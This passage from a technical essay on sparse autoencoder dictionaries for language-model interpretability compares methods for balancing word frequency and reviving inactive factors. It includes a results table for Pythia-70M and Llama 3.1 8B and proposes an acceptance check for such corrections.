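A dictionary can use its factors evenly and still describe rare words badly. For example, it could have 100 factors that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens but all describe common words in different contexts. Conversely, a dictionary that gives every word equal weight should still use its factors unevenly, with a factor for nouns far more active than one for tree frogs.

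*Self-Adaptive Reconstruction with Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Embeddings* (2024) balances words. It multiplies each token's squared error by

max(θ, 1 − λ × frequency)

where θ is a minimum weight. Suppose frequency is a word's share of tokens, λ is 10 and θ is 0.4. A word that makes up 5 per cent of tokens gets a weight of 0.5, and one that makes up 0.01 per cent gets 0.999. The common word's total influence falls from 500 times that of the rarer word to about 250 times. This is much milder than dividing by frequency, and it affects only the most common words. It is less likely to make a dictionary fit noise in rare words, but it also leaves most of the imbalance in place.

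Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, try to reduce the number of factors that are never active. Their SAE minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢhᵢ + λ₂ Σ hᵢ²

where x̂ is the reconstruction and hᵢ is the activation of factor i. The weight wᵢ adapts during training:

wᵢ = √(reference activity / average activity of factor i)

The reference is the average activity of the most active 5 per cent of factors, and the weight must stay between 0.01 and 10. The table compares this SAE with a top-k SAE without any of the usual methods for reviving inactive factors.

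| Model | Active factors per token | Inactive factors, top-k | Inactive factors, adaptive | Explained variance, top-k | Explained variance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M | about 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

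The adaptive SAE usually had fewer inactive factors, but its reconstructions were always worse, and much worse on the larger model.

It is unclear why the method works. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use to a heavier penalty on very active factors, but their formula penalises those factors less. The weight is 2 for a factor with a quarter of the reference activity and 0.5 for one with four times the reference activity. The squared penalty is a more likely explanation. If two factors point in the same direction, an activation of 4 on one of them adds 16 to the sum of squares, while an activation of 2 on each adds only 8. The penalty is therefore lower when similar factors share activity, which keeps more of them in use but could spread one meaning over several factors.

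*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tested several more direct methods on data with 16,384 known features. One of them, MinFire, keeps each factor's strongest activation in every batch during the first 90 per cent of training, so that no factor stays inactive for long. Such methods improved recovery of the known features, including the rarest. But the number of active factors also differed between methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each change.

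These results are encouraging for rare features, but a real dictionary might also gain active factors that nobody can name. A revived factor may represent a rare meaning that was missing from the dictionary, or it may fit noise. Chaudhry and colleagues did not assess whether people could interpret their factors.

The reweighted SAE of Cui and colleagues gives less weight to errors in the entries of the input vector that mix more meanings. This may help with polysemantic factors, but it doesn't balance words or factors, or otherwise target frequency.

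### An acceptance check

A correction should pass three tests before anyone relies on the new dictionary. Researchers should choose the threshold for a frequency factor, the list of clear factors and the frequency bands in advance, since otherwise they can easily pick ones that make the correction look good. They should also train the dictionary from several random starts, both with and without the correction.

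**There should be fewer frequency factors**, as counted with the density-adjusted rank correlation from the frequency test. The count could also fall because frequency has spread thinly over many factors, so it helps to check how well all the activations together predict a word's frequency. For All-but-the-Top, a good control is to remove the same number of other directions with similar variance.

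**Clear factors should survive.** For each clear factor in the old dictionary, we find the factor in the new one whose activations correlate most closely with its own over the whole vocabulary. Comparing directions is less reliable, because whitening distorts the space and retraining the vectors can rotate it. The baseline is the survival rate after retraining from a new random start without the correction. If 90 per cent of clear factors survive retraining alone and 75 per cent survive retraining with the correction, the correction has probably removed about 15 per cent of the original clear factors.

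The factors most at risk of being lost need a separate count. They include grammatical factors such as "superlative" and factors for rare but specific subjects, such as place names or technical terms. There are so few function-word factors that an average over all clear factors could hide the loss of every one of them.

Reconstruction error should be reported separately for rare and common words, because an average over types or tokens alone can be misleading. Suppose common words make up 10 per cent of types and 80 per cent of tokens. A correction raises the relative error of common words from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers that of rare words from 0.50 to 0.45. The average error then falls from 0.46 to 0.43 over types but rises from 0.18 to 0.25 over tokens.

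More than two frequency bands are better. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* divides its known features into fifths by frequency, and reports both how many features the SAE found and how accurately it detected when they were active. For a language model, the bands should be based on single tokens, because Dooms and Wilhelm found that error depended less on frequency for pairs of tokens.

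The report should also state how much of the original variation the correction removed. In the four-word example, removing the first component discards 80 per cent of the variation around the average. A dictionary with two factors could then reconstruct the remainder almost perfectly, but its low error would not reflect the variation already discarded.

A correction that passes all three tests may still not reduce the number of unclear factors. To find out, someone has to label the factors from both dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each factor came from. If the frequency factors disappear but just as many factors still can't be named, word frequency was not the main reason factors were unclear.
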